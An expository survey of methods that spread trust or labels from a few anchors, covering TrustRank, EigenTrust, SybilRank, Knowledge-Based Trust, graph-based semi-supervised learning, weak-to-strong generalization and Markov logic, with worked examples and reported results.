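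A common test is to hide some known entries, infer them from the rest, and compare the inferred values with the hidden ones. This measures accuracy only on entries like the hidden ones. For example, viewers mostly rate films they chose to watch, so a method that predicts their hidden ratings well may do worse on films they avoided.

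## Ranking websites and users by their links to trusted seeds

A link from one website to another is a much weaker relation than "same" or "is 5 m higher than", because it doesn't determine anything about the second site. But if people who run honest sites rarely link to dishonest ones, a link from an honest site is some evidence that the second site is honest too. Researchers have used such evidence to extend human judgements of a few websites or user accounts, called *seeds*, to millions of others.

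### TrustRank

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) wanted to separate reputable pages from *web spam*, pages designed to mislead search engines. For example, a spammer might create thousands of pages that all link to one target, because search engines tend to rank a page higher when many others link to it. People can easily recognise blatant spam, but they can't inspect the whole web.

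TrustRank relies on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call *approximate isolation*, meaning that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Trust can therefore pass from a page to those it links to, but not in the other direction, because spam pages often link to good ones. Good pages do sometimes link to bad ones, because spammers post links on unmoderated message boards and build *honey pots*, which are useful pages that attract links from good sites but contain hidden links to spam.

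Because of these exceptions, trust should weaken with distance from the seeds. In TrustRank, each page divides its trust equally among the pages it links to, since people who add hundreds of links probably choose them less carefully. Each step also multiplies the trust by a decay factor α, usually 0.85. The scores satisfy

t = αTt + (1 − α)d,

where t lists the trust scores. If page q links to page p, the matrix T has an entry of 1 divided by the number of links on q, and otherwise the entry is 0. The list d gives each of k good seeds a value of 1/k and every other page 0. A computer starts with t = d and recalculates t until it settles. PageRank, a well-known measure of a page's importance, uses the same formula but gives every page an equal share of d.

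Suppose A, B and C are good pages and S is spam. A links to B and C, B links to A and C, C links to A and S, and S links to A and C. The link from C to S is the only one from a good page to spam. Somebody has checked A, which is the only seed.

| | A (seed) | B | C | S (spam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.150 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0.511 | 0.064 | 0.244 | 0.181 |
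| After three steps | 0.358 | 0.217 | 0.321 | 0.104 |
| Final TrustRank | 0.404 | 0.171 | 0.298 | 0.127 |
| PageRank | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.175 |

In the first step, A sends B and C 0.425 each and receives 0.15 for being the seed. In the second step, C passes S half of its trust multiplied by the decay factor.

Swapping A with C and B with S leaves the same eight links, so PageRank gives B and S the same score. As with the six true-or-false claims, only outside information can break this symmetry, and here the seed provides it. S still gets about three quarters of B's score through a single bad link. C scores higher than B even though it links to spam, because three pages link to C and only one links to B.

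### The AltaVista experiment

A good seed leads to many other pages. Finding the set of seeds that reaches the most pages is NP-complete, so Gyöngyi and colleagues approximated it with *inverse PageRank*, which is PageRank with every link reversed. A page scores well if it links to many pages that in turn link to many others.

The researchers tested TrustRank on the pages that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31,003,946 sites. Many of the sites with the highest inverse PageRank were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its links. The researchers therefore took the top 25,000 sites and kept only the roughly 7,900 that appeared in major directories. They inspected the top 1,250 of these and accepted 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable organisation, such as a university or company,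 which made the site less likely to deteriorate.

To evaluate the results, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The first group contained 86 sites and the last contained 5 million. They inspected 50 random sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. They then ranked the sites by TrustRank and divided them into groups of the same sizes as before.

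Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second PageRank group were spam, and the share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. TrustRank was less useful lower down. In its top ten groups, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole usable sample. These groups contained only 55% of the good sites. Gyöngyi judged the sites after watching experts work, so the results also depend on one person's idea of spam.

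### How seeds fail

More than a third of the sites in the AltaVista data had no links from other sites. Unless they were seeds, their trust was zero, whether they were good or bad. Sites with links can also receive little trust if they are far from every seed. If every page has ten links, each link passes on 8.5% of a page's trust, so a path of three links passes on only 0.06%.

Seed selection can make this worse for some groups of sites. The AltaVista seeds all came from major directories and belonged to established organisations, so truthful sites that such organisations rarely link to would tend to score poorly. The evaluation may have missed some of these errors because Gyöngyi could not judge 43 of the sampled sites, most of which were East Asian sites without an English translation.

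A spammer can also buy links from trusted pages, and the formula counts these links like any others. But adding more spam pages does not increase the trust gained this way. If an amount x of trust enters a group of pages that link only to one another, their total trust F satisfies F = x + αF. With α = 0.85, F is about 6.7x, however many pages the group contains. In PageRank, every new page also brings its own small share of d.

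A compromised seed does more damage. If somebody had mistakenly approved S instead of A in the four-page example, S would score 0.277 and B only 0.127. Using more seeds reduces the effect of such a mistake, because the final scores are the average of those each seed would produce alone. But one bad seed among 178 would still have at least 0.15/178 of the original trust, more than 26,000 times the average site's score in the AltaVista data. The mistake would not show up in the calculation, which has a solution for any choice of seeds. Seeds can't be checked against each other the way surveyors check benchmarks, because two seeds never contradict each other.

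### Reputation in file-sharing networks

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, had already used nearly the same formula for networks in which strangers exchange files. Each user, or *peer*, rates every other peer by the number of good downloads from it minus the number of bad ones. EigenTrust replaces negative ratings with zero, then scales the ratings each peer gives so that they add up to 1. These ratings take the place of links, and a few *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's designers, serve as seeds. Peers are then more likely to download from others with high trust scores, but they have a 10% chance of choosing a peer with no trust, so that newcomers can build a reputation.

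EigenTrust assumes that peers who share good files also rate others honestly. Kamvar and colleagues simulated four kinds of attack in networks with three pre-trusted peers.

| Behaviour of malicious peers | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|
| Act separately and always send fake files | About 10% of downloads are fake |
| Always send fake files and rate one another highly | About 10% are fake, compared with 87% without EigenTrust, when 40% of peers are malicious |
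| Rate one another highly but send good files half the time | 28% are fake when 20 of 73 peers are malicious |
| Some send only good files, but give high ratings to others who send fakes | About 5,000 fake downloads for 500 good uploads |

Honest peers also sent bad files by mistake 5% of the time. The last attack was the most efficient, causing about twice as many fake downloads as the third for the same number of good uploads. It works because the peers who send good files earn real trust and then pass it to the others through dishonest ratings.

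The pre-trusted peers stopped the second attack. Without them, peers who rated only one another would have trapped trust within their group and gained high scores. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a pre-trusted peer must never belong to such a group, but their simulations do not include that case.

### Distrust

Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) explain in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* why it is harder to spread distrust from bad seeds than trust from good ones. If Ann trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Ann has some reason to trust Carol. But if Ann distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Carol, Ann could plausibly conclude either that she should trust Carol as her enemy's enemy, or that anyone whom even Bob distrusts must be worse than Bob.

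The first conclusion treats distrust like an "opposite" relation, in which two reversals cancel. Around a loop with an odd number of distrustful links, this reasoning implies that each person distrusts themselves. Unlike relations between claims, people's opinions of one another don't have to be consistent, so such a loop doesn't reveal an error.

Guha and colleagues compared several approaches using data from Epinions, a review site whose users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The data contained 841,372 such ratings, 85% of them positive. They hid 3,250 ratings, one at a time, and predicted each from the others. The results below are for the settings that gave the lowest overall error.

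| Method | Errors among all hidden ratings | Errors when half are distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict trust | 15% | 50% |
| Ignore distrust | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Let distrust spread one step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Let distrust spread as far as trust | 7.9% | 18.0% |

In the one-step method, someone who distrusts Bob ignores Bob's opinions of others. The method was not always the best, and with some settings it did worse than ignoring distrust altogether. In *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues also describe how hard it is to find a model that is both logically consistent and psychologically plausible.

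### Fake accounts at Tuenti

Staff at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, looked for fake accounts by inspecting those that other users had reported. Only about 5% of the inspected accounts were fake, according to *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012). The paper proposes an alternative, SybilRank, which spreads trust from verified accounts through friendships. It assumes that fake accounts have few friendships with real users, although they can have any number with one another.

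At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. Unlike TrustRank, SybilRank doesn't keep returning trust to the seeds, so if it ran indefinitely, each account's trust would become proportional to its number of friends, and the choice of seeds would no longer matter. SybilRank therefore stops after about log n steps in a network of n accounts. By then, trust has spread widely among real users, but little has reached the fakes. Dividing each account's trust by its number of friends gives most real users similar scores and most fakes lower ones.

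Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many fake accounts can rank above real users. If real users are well connected and the g friendships between fake and real accounts are random, that number grows at most in proportion to g log n, where n is the total number of accounts. Attackers therefore gain little from creating more fakes unless those fakes also befriend real users.

Biased seed coverage is a risk here too, because people form communities with few links between them. If all the seeds are in one community, real users elsewhere can look like fakes. The researchers used software to find communities in Tuenti's network of 11 million users, then inspected a few accounts in each to choose seeds. In simulations with five communities, placing seeds in all of them improved the performance of SybilRank and the two other methods tested.

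At Tuenti, all of the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. The researchers inspected random samples from higher in the list and found that about 90% of the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts were fake. Above that, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%. The researchers estimated that staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours using the ranking, compared with 10,300 hours using user reports. Tuenti kept confidential the share of fakes that SybilRank missed.

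The abrupt fall occurred because some fakes had befriended many real users, contrary to SybilRank's main assumption. A later system, Íntegro, tries to predict which real users are likely to befriend fakes. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti, Íntegro's precision, the share of suspected accounts that really are fake, was up to ten times SybilRank's. In SybilRank's earlier list, 90% of the bottom 200,000 accounts were fake, so precision there could not have improved that much.

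### Judging sources by their facts

Links can show that a site is popular or reputable without showing that its claims are true. *Plato's Cave* (2026), which describes a system for checking research papers, criticises trust propagation for not examining the claims themselves. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) presents a method developed at Google for judging websites by the accuracy of their claims.

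The reasoning is circular, since a source is accurate if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if accurate sources state it. The method starts with an assumed accuracy of 80% for every source and calculates the probability that each fact is correct. It then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, and repeats both steps.

Suppose a question has one correct answer and n false ones. A source with accuracy A multiplies the weight of the answer it gives by nA/(1 − A), which is 15 if A = 0.6 and n = 10. In an example from Dong and colleagues, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. American has a weight of 15⁴ = 50,625, Kenyan has a weight of 15² = 225, and each of the nine other answers has a weight of 1. The probability that Obama is American is therefore 0.995.

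As with agreeing witnesses, this calculation requires the sources to be independent. If three more sites copied the Kenyan answer, its weight would rise to 15⁵ and its probability to 0.94. If the pages contained no other facts, the next round would rate the five wrong pages as accurate and the four correct ones as inaccurate. Dong and colleagues note that some websites copy from others, and that detecting this across billions of sources was still unsolved.

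When each question has only two possible answers, reversing every answer and changing each source's accuracy from A to 1 − A fits the data equally well. Assuming that sources are right 80% of the time favours one of these solutions, but known facts are a better guide. Dong and colleagues tried estimating the initial accuracies from Freebase, a large database of facts, which reduced their main model's average squared error from 0.105 to 0.054. The answers used to measure the error also came largely from Freebase, so the improvement may be smaller for other facts.

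The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than 2 billion webpages. The software made far more mistakes than the pages themselves, so the model separately estimates whether a page really states each fact. Otherwise, the software's errors would make accurate websites look unreliable.

Dong and colleagues then checked 100 random websites with accuracy scores above 0.9. They judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The method can therefore recognise truthful sites that have few links. However, it needs enough facts from a site to score it, and the software found at least five on only 5.6 million of 26 million websites. The facts can be trivial, as when a website about Hindi films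 repeatedly states that their language is Hindi.

### Sources in AI search

AI systems that search the web often favour established sources. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), more than 75% of the health sources that ChatGPT cited came from established outlets such as medical institutions, government agencies, journals and Wikipedia. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that AI search engines cite a fairly small set of websites repeatedly and many others rarely. Among citations to the 25 most cited websites, 33% went to government sites and 15% to Wikipedia. Relying on well-known sources may keep out some spam, but it can also exclude accurate but little-known sites.

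Measurements of credibility have a similar gap. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) uses existing ratings of about 8,000 websites, supplemented by broad categories such as government and research. It excludes unrated websites from its credibility scores. If an assistant cited 100 sources and 57 of the 60 rated ones were credible, its score would be 95%, however unreliable the other 40 were.

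One way to fill the gap is to predict the missing ratings. *CrediBench* (2025) tested models that predict a website's credibility from its links, its text or both. Links were useful, but models using only text did better than those using only links.

*DataRecycle* (2026), a system that compiles data from web sources, scores each document on its number of references, information density and neutrality of tone. The score is a rough guide to source quality, not a probability that a claim is true. It is easier to manipulate than TrustRank because publishers can add references to their own pages, while a good TrustRank score requires links from other sites that are already trusted.

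## Spreading a few labels across similar examples

Unlike websites, photographs and documents usually don't contain links, but researchers can link them by measuring how similar they are. Assuming that similar examples usually belong to the same class, a few examples labelled by people can serve as anchor facts for many unlabelled ones. This approach is called *semi-supervised learning*.

### Averaging over neighbours

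Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, give the link between examples i and j a weight wᵢⱼ that shrinks as the distance between them grows. Labelled examples keep their values, 0 for one class and 1 for the other. Every unlabelled example j takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

f(j) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ f(i) / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ.

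Values with this property are *harmonic*, and in a connected network only one set of them fits the labels. A computer can find them by repeating the averaging until the values settle. Examples with values above 0.5 then go into class 1.

Suppose five points lie on a line, each linked to the next, and only the two ends have labels.

| | Point 1 (labelled) | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 (labelled) |
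|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal links | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Link between points 3 and 4 is a tenth as strong | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 1 |

When the links have equal weights, the middle point is tied between the two labels. Weakening one link breaks the tie, because most of the change in value then occurs across that link, which joins dissimilar examples. Each value is also the probability that a random walk from that point reaches a point labeled 1 before one labeled 0, if the walk chooses each link with probability proportional to its weight.

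The same calculation would adjust a levelling network in which every measured height difference was zero and the surveyors held two conflicting benchmarks fixed. As in levelling, an error in an anchor spreads to other points. If somebody mislabels point 5 as 0, all five values become 0. Zhu and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, but suggest moving a doubtful label to an extra point linked to the example, so that the example's other neighbours can outweigh it.

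### Too few labels for too much data

Adding unlabelled examples can make the harmonic method fail. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) prove in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* that if the number of labels stays fixed while the unlabelled data grow without limit, the solution in two or more dimensions becomes almost constant, with a narrow spike at each label.

The harmonic values minimise the total of wᵢⱼ(f(i) − f(j))² over all links, which penalises steep changes. A spike of radius ε and height 1 has a slope of about 1/ε, so its penalty per unit of volume is about 1/ε². In d dimensions its volume is proportional to εᵈ, so the total penalty is proportional to ε^(d−2). In three dimensions, halving the radius halves the penalty, so minimising it leads to ever narrower spikes. In two dimensions, a differently shaped spike also reduces the penalty towards zero, though more slowly.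 On a line, narrowing the spike raises the penalty, so values there change gradually from one label to the next.

The random walk gives another explanation. In a very large network with few labels, a walker takes so many steps before reaching a label that its starting point hardly affects which one it reaches.

Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two clusters in a plane and labelled two points in each. Splitting the computed values halfway between the two label values misclassified 45% of the points. The values still differed slightly between the clusters, and a better threshold gave sensible results, but somebody with only four labels might not know where to set it.

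### Poisson learning

Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) found in *Poisson Learning* that a similar shift caused nearly all of the failure in a larger test. They labelled one image of each digit in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The harmonic method gives every image a score for each digit and chooses the digit with the highest score. Its accuracy was only 16%, because almost every image had nearly the same ten scores. Those scores depended on how strongly each labelled image happened to be linked to its neighbours, so one digit could score highest for almost every image. When the researchers subtracted the common scores before choosing, accuracy rose to 85.9%.

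Poisson learning builds this correction into the method. It no longer fixes the values of labelled examples, but treats each label as a source that feeds into the network. The scores u satisfy

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(u(i) − u(j)) = yᵢ − ȳ

at each labelled example i, where yᵢ is its label and ȳ is the average label. At unlabelled examples the right-hand side is zero. Random walkers in effect set out from the labelled examples, and each example counts their visits. Subtracting ȳ removes the visits that walkers make after they have lost all trace of where they started. On the five-point line with equal links, the scores are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the same pattern as before but centred on zero.

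Calder and colleagues repeated their tests with 100 random choices of labelled images. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing images) and Cifar-10 (photographs), each of which has ten classes.

| Labels per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, harmonic | 16.1 | 28.2 | 42.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| MNIST, Poisson | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
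| FashionMNIST, harmonic | 18.4 | 32.5 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| FashionMNIST, Poisson | 60.8 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Cifar-10, harmonic | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Cifar-10, Poisson | 40.7 | 46.5 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 53.8 |

The harmonic method works well with more labels, and reached about 95% on MNIST with 16 per class. Poisson learning can't make up for poor links between examples. An extended version that also uses the true size of each class reached 96.5% on MNIST with one label per class, but only 41.8% on Cifar-10, where similar-looking photographs more often show different things.

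### When a student can correct its teacher

People can have a fallible model, the *teacher*, label thousands of examples instead of labelling a few correctly themselves. A second model, the *student*, then trains on these labels and can become more accurate than the teacher, even though the teacher makes mistakes.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) give conditions that guarantee this. They treat two examples as neighbours if small changes, such as cropping an image, could make them nearly identical. A class has *expansion* with factor c if the neighbourhood of every sufficiently small group of its examples is at least c times as large as the group, or covers the whole class. The student must fit the teacher's labels while giving neighbours the same answer.

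Suppose a class contains 1,000 reviews, the teacher mislabels 100 of them, and c is 6. If the student copies 50 of the mistakes, it must give the same wrong answer to all their neighbours in the class, of which there are at least 300. The teacher mislabelled at most 100 of those, so the student must contradict at least 200 correct labels to agree with 50 wrong ones. Correcting the 50 would fit the teacher's labels better. Copying mistakes can fit the labels as well as correcting them only if the student copies 20 or fewer, since 20 reviews have at least 120 neighbours, of which 100 could be mislabelled, leaving 20 correct labels to contradict. The proof also allows up to 20 new mistakes, so the student's error rate is at most 4%, compared with the teacher's 10%.

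In general, the bound is

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ is the share of examples that a small change could move into another class. The theorem requires c to be above 3 and the teacher to mislabel less than a third of every class. With c above 1 and no labels at all, a similar method can still separate the classes, but it can't tell which is which, just as relations alone could not distinguish the six claims from their reversal.

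### Wrong labels and missing labels

Interest in these conditions grew after Burns and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2 on language tasks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the result as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish between two things such a student may do, which are correcting the teacher's wrong labels and classifying examples the teacher left unlabelled. Correcting labels depends on links between correctly and wrongly labelled examples, while classifying unlabelled examples depends on their links to both of those groups. Wei and colleagues' guarantee requires a student that answers consistently across whole neighbourhoods, but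 Lang and colleagues also prove bounds for a student that gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours.

One experiment tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review negative if "horrible" appeared more often than "incredible", labelled it positive if "incredible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained language model's numerical representations of the text. Paraphrases of a review counted as its neighbours.

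| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion between right and wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the teacher gave no label | 16% | 29% |

The student's error figures are the worst from five training runs. The expansion figures compare shares of two different groups, so they are not on the same scale as c in the earlier example. The bounds correctly indicated that the student would correct mistakes on negative reviews and might not on positive ones. Coverage succeeded for both, since guessing would be wrong half the time. The evidence comes from one small task, and the researchers could only estimate expansion because finding the group with the fewest neighbours takes too much computation.

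Such gains have possible explanations other than expansion. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that, in a mathematical model of simple neural networks, the student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's. In other theories, the gain depends on stopping the student's training before it learns the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments with language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

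### When the mistakes form a cluster

Expansion fails if wrongly labelled examples are similar mainly to one another. Suppose the 100 mislabelled reviews all praise war films for showing horrible events, and their only neighbours are each other. The student can copy all 100 mistakes without contradicting any correct label, and correcting them would worsen its fit, so the best-fitting student reproduces them all. More reviews labelled by the same teacher would not help, but one correct label inside the cluster would reveal a problem.

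*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares how systematic and random label errors affect student models. Some students trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, and others trained on labels with the same share of random errors. The paper scores students by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases. On one set of tissue images, where 27.2% of labels were wrong, BiomedCLIP's systematic errors lowered the student's AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random errors did. For skin lesions, the gap was about 0.19 when the student also had up to 100 correct labels, and 0.075 when it had 1,000. But on chest X-rays, students did slightly better with BiomedCLIP's errors than with random ones.

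Unlabelled examples can't always show whether a teacher will help. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the students' predictions are identical but the correct answers differ, so only correct labels can distinguish them. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the mean squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. For the linear students in the paper, the number of correct labels needed to decide how much to trust each of m teachers depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, rather than on the size of the student.

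### Tests on language models

Arithmetic allows a controlled comparison of random and systematic errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained on its own answers to progressively longer problems, up to 18 digits. For 19-digit problems, the researchers replaced some of the training answers with random numbers of the same length. The model still performed well when 80% of the answers were random. When overall accuracy was similar, the model's own mistakes did more harm than random answers, which would make sense if a model can learn a consistent mistake but finds no pattern in random ones.

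Weak teachers can also help in some ways and hurt in others. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used smaller language models as teachers while training larger ones on 50 billion tokens (pieces of text). The students became better at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text. But every smaller teacher made the largest student, which had 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting text like its training data.

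Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used correct labels to decide which of a weak teacher's answers to keep. They trained a small neural network on labelled questions to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether its answer was right. They then applied the network to different question sets, without training it on any correct answers from those sets, and trained students on the answers it rated most likely to be right. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

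| Teacher and its accuracy | Student | Before training | Random teacher answers | Most trusted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1 | OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6 | Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3 | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

All three students were better than their teachers before any training, so beating the teacher is not evidence that they corrected its labels. The gain over the untrained student is more informative. Unfiltered answers gave Qwen3-14B most of the available improvement but gave OLMo2-13B very little. Both teachers were wrong too often for Wei and colleagues' guarantee to apply. The experiment also did not measure expansion, so it can't show whether expansion explains the difference.

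The filter worked mainly by removing errors from the student's training data. Ninety-eight percent of the general-knowledge answers it kept from Qwen3-0.6B were correct. Keeping only answers on which two weak teachers agreed was less effective, and brought OLMo2-13B to just 76.7%. In five of the eight general-knowledge comparisons, students trained on filtered answers were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on correct ones, and in one they were better. But the filter became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

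## Reasoning from uncertain facts and rules with Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic

Links between similar examples all mean roughly that the two examples probably share a label. A knowledge base needs more varied relations, such as "if a student wrote a paper, so did the student's advisor". Most such rules have exceptions, but in ordinary logic one exception makes a general rule false, and two contradictory rules entail every statement. Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic avoid this by giving rules weights, which turns them into soft constraints on whatever the anchor facts don't determine.

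### Markov logic

A *Markov logic network*, as Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, define it, is a list of logical rules with a weight for each. The rules are general, for example "if x and y are friends, either both smoke or neither does". *Grounding* replaces the variables with every combination of names in the database, so two people turn this rule into four ground rules. A possible world x makes every ground claim either true or false, and its probability is

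P(x) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢnᵢ(x)) / Z,

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of its ground versions that hold in x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An anchor fact removes the worlds that contradict it. If all the weights are equal and grow without limit, the worlds that break a rule disappear and the consistent world-views become equally likely, provided there are any.

Suppose A is an anchor fact and the only rule is "A implies B", with a weight of 1.5. The world in which B is true scores e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the world in which B is false scores 1. The probability of B is therefore 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

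Now add "B implies C" with the same weight.

| B | C | Rules that hold | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | both | e³ ≈ 20.1 | 0.60 |
| true | false | A implies B | e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 | 0.13 |
| false | true | B implies C | e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 | 0.13 |
| false | false | B implies C | e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 | 0.13 |

B and C now both have a probability of about 0.73. The new rule lowered the probability of B although nobody had found evidence against it. "B implies C" holds in both worlds where B is false, but in only one of the two where B is true. Summed over the two values of C, the rule contributes about 9.0 to the worlds without B and 5.5 to the worlds with it, which multiplies the odds of B by 0.61.

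The effect grows with each unchecked consequence. If B implied ten unchecked claims, each through a rule of weight 1.5, its probability would fall to about 3%, even if all ten rules were correct. If C is the only consequence, finding that C is true brings B's probability back to 0.82 but no higher, because the rule then holds whether or not B does. Finding that C is false lowers it to 0.5.

Somebody might give a rule a weight of 1.5 because it seems right 82% of the time and log(0.82/0.18) is about 1.5. That works for a single rule whose premise is known. In the larger network, C still has a probability of 0.82 if B is true, but a rule's weight doesn't determine how likely its premise is. Richardson and Domingos warn that weights and probabilities no longer correspond one to one when rules share claims. They suggest writing down how often each rule should hold and then fitting all the weights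 together. They also found it useful to give each kind of claim its own weight, which roughly represents how often it is true. In the example, a weight of 0.49 on B restores its probability to 0.82 and gives C a probability of 0.76.

The size of the database matters for the same reason. A rule of the form "B implies something about every person" has more ground versions in a larger population, so the same weights can make B likely in a small town and unlikely in a city. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026) prove in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* that, in some very simple networks, the probability of some statements never converges as the number of objects grows. Arbitrarily small changes to the weights can also radically change how a network behaves on large domains.

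### Predicting advisors at a university

Richardson and Domingos tested Markov logic on data about the computer science department at the University of Washington. They collected 3,380 facts, out of about 4.1 million possible ones, from its website and a publication database. Four volunteers who knew the department but had not seen the data wrote 96 rules, such as "each student has at most one advisor". Some of the rules contradicted one another.

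The task was to predict which people advised which students. The researchers divided the data into five research areas, learned the weights from four and tested the network on the fifth, rotating through all five. In one version, the network had every other kind of fact. In a harder version, it also had to infer who was a student and who was a professor. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one when true cases are rare.

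| Method | All other facts known | Students and professors unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' rules with learned weights | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| Volunteers' rules, logic only | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Bayesian network | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The logic-only method counted how often each claim was true in the worlds that satisfied the most ground rules. It did worse when it had to infer the intermediate facts, but Markov logic did not.

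Even the best score is low. Richardson and Domingos attribute much of this to the data, which contained enough information to identify only a minority of the advisors. Their training method also treats every fact missing from the database as false, so an incomplete set of anchor facts gives the network some wrong weights as well as fewer facts to reason from.

The researchers also used a program called CLAUDIEN to rewrite the volunteers' rules to fit the training data. Adding the rewritten rules raised the logic-only score from 0.059 to 0.084 but cut the Markov logic score from 0.215 to 0.011. The average log-likelihood fell from −0.052 to −3.905, so the typical probability the network gave to the correct answer dropped from 95% to 2%. Since the same rules helped the method without weights, the problem is more likely to be the weights than the rules. The training method may be the cause,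 because it scores each claim as if all the claims around it were already known, while in the test the network had to infer whole groups of related claims at once.

### Probabilistic soft logic

*Probabilistic soft logic*, or PSL, also uses weighted rules, but each claim has a truth value anywhere from 0 to 1. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, describe the language and its mathematics. It replaces the usual logical operators with those of Łukasiewicz logic:

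x and y = max(x + y − 1, 0)

x or y = min(x + y, 1)

not x = 1 − x

These agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1. A rule's *distance to satisfaction* is 1 minus its truth value. For "x implies y", which means "not x or y", the distance is max(x − y, 0), so the rule is fully satisfied whenever y is at least as true as x. PSL gives an assignment of values a probability density proportional to

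exp(−Σⱼ wⱼdⱼᵖ),

where dⱼ is the distance for ground rule j and p is 1 or 2, depending on whether the user wants linear or squared penalties. Rules can also be hard constraints.

People normally use PSL to find the most probable assignment. In the earlier example, if A is 1, the two rules have a total penalty of zero when B and C are both 1, so PSL chooses that assignment, and B is 1 with or without the second rule. Part of the contrast with Markov logic comes from comparing a most probable assignment with marginal probabilities. The most probable world in Markov logic also makes B and C true, with a probability of 0.60. And if one averages over PSL's whole density, adding the second rule lowers B, as it does in Markov logic.

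| | B with one rule | B with both rules | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov logic, probability | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PSL, most probable value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PSL, average value with linear penalties | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
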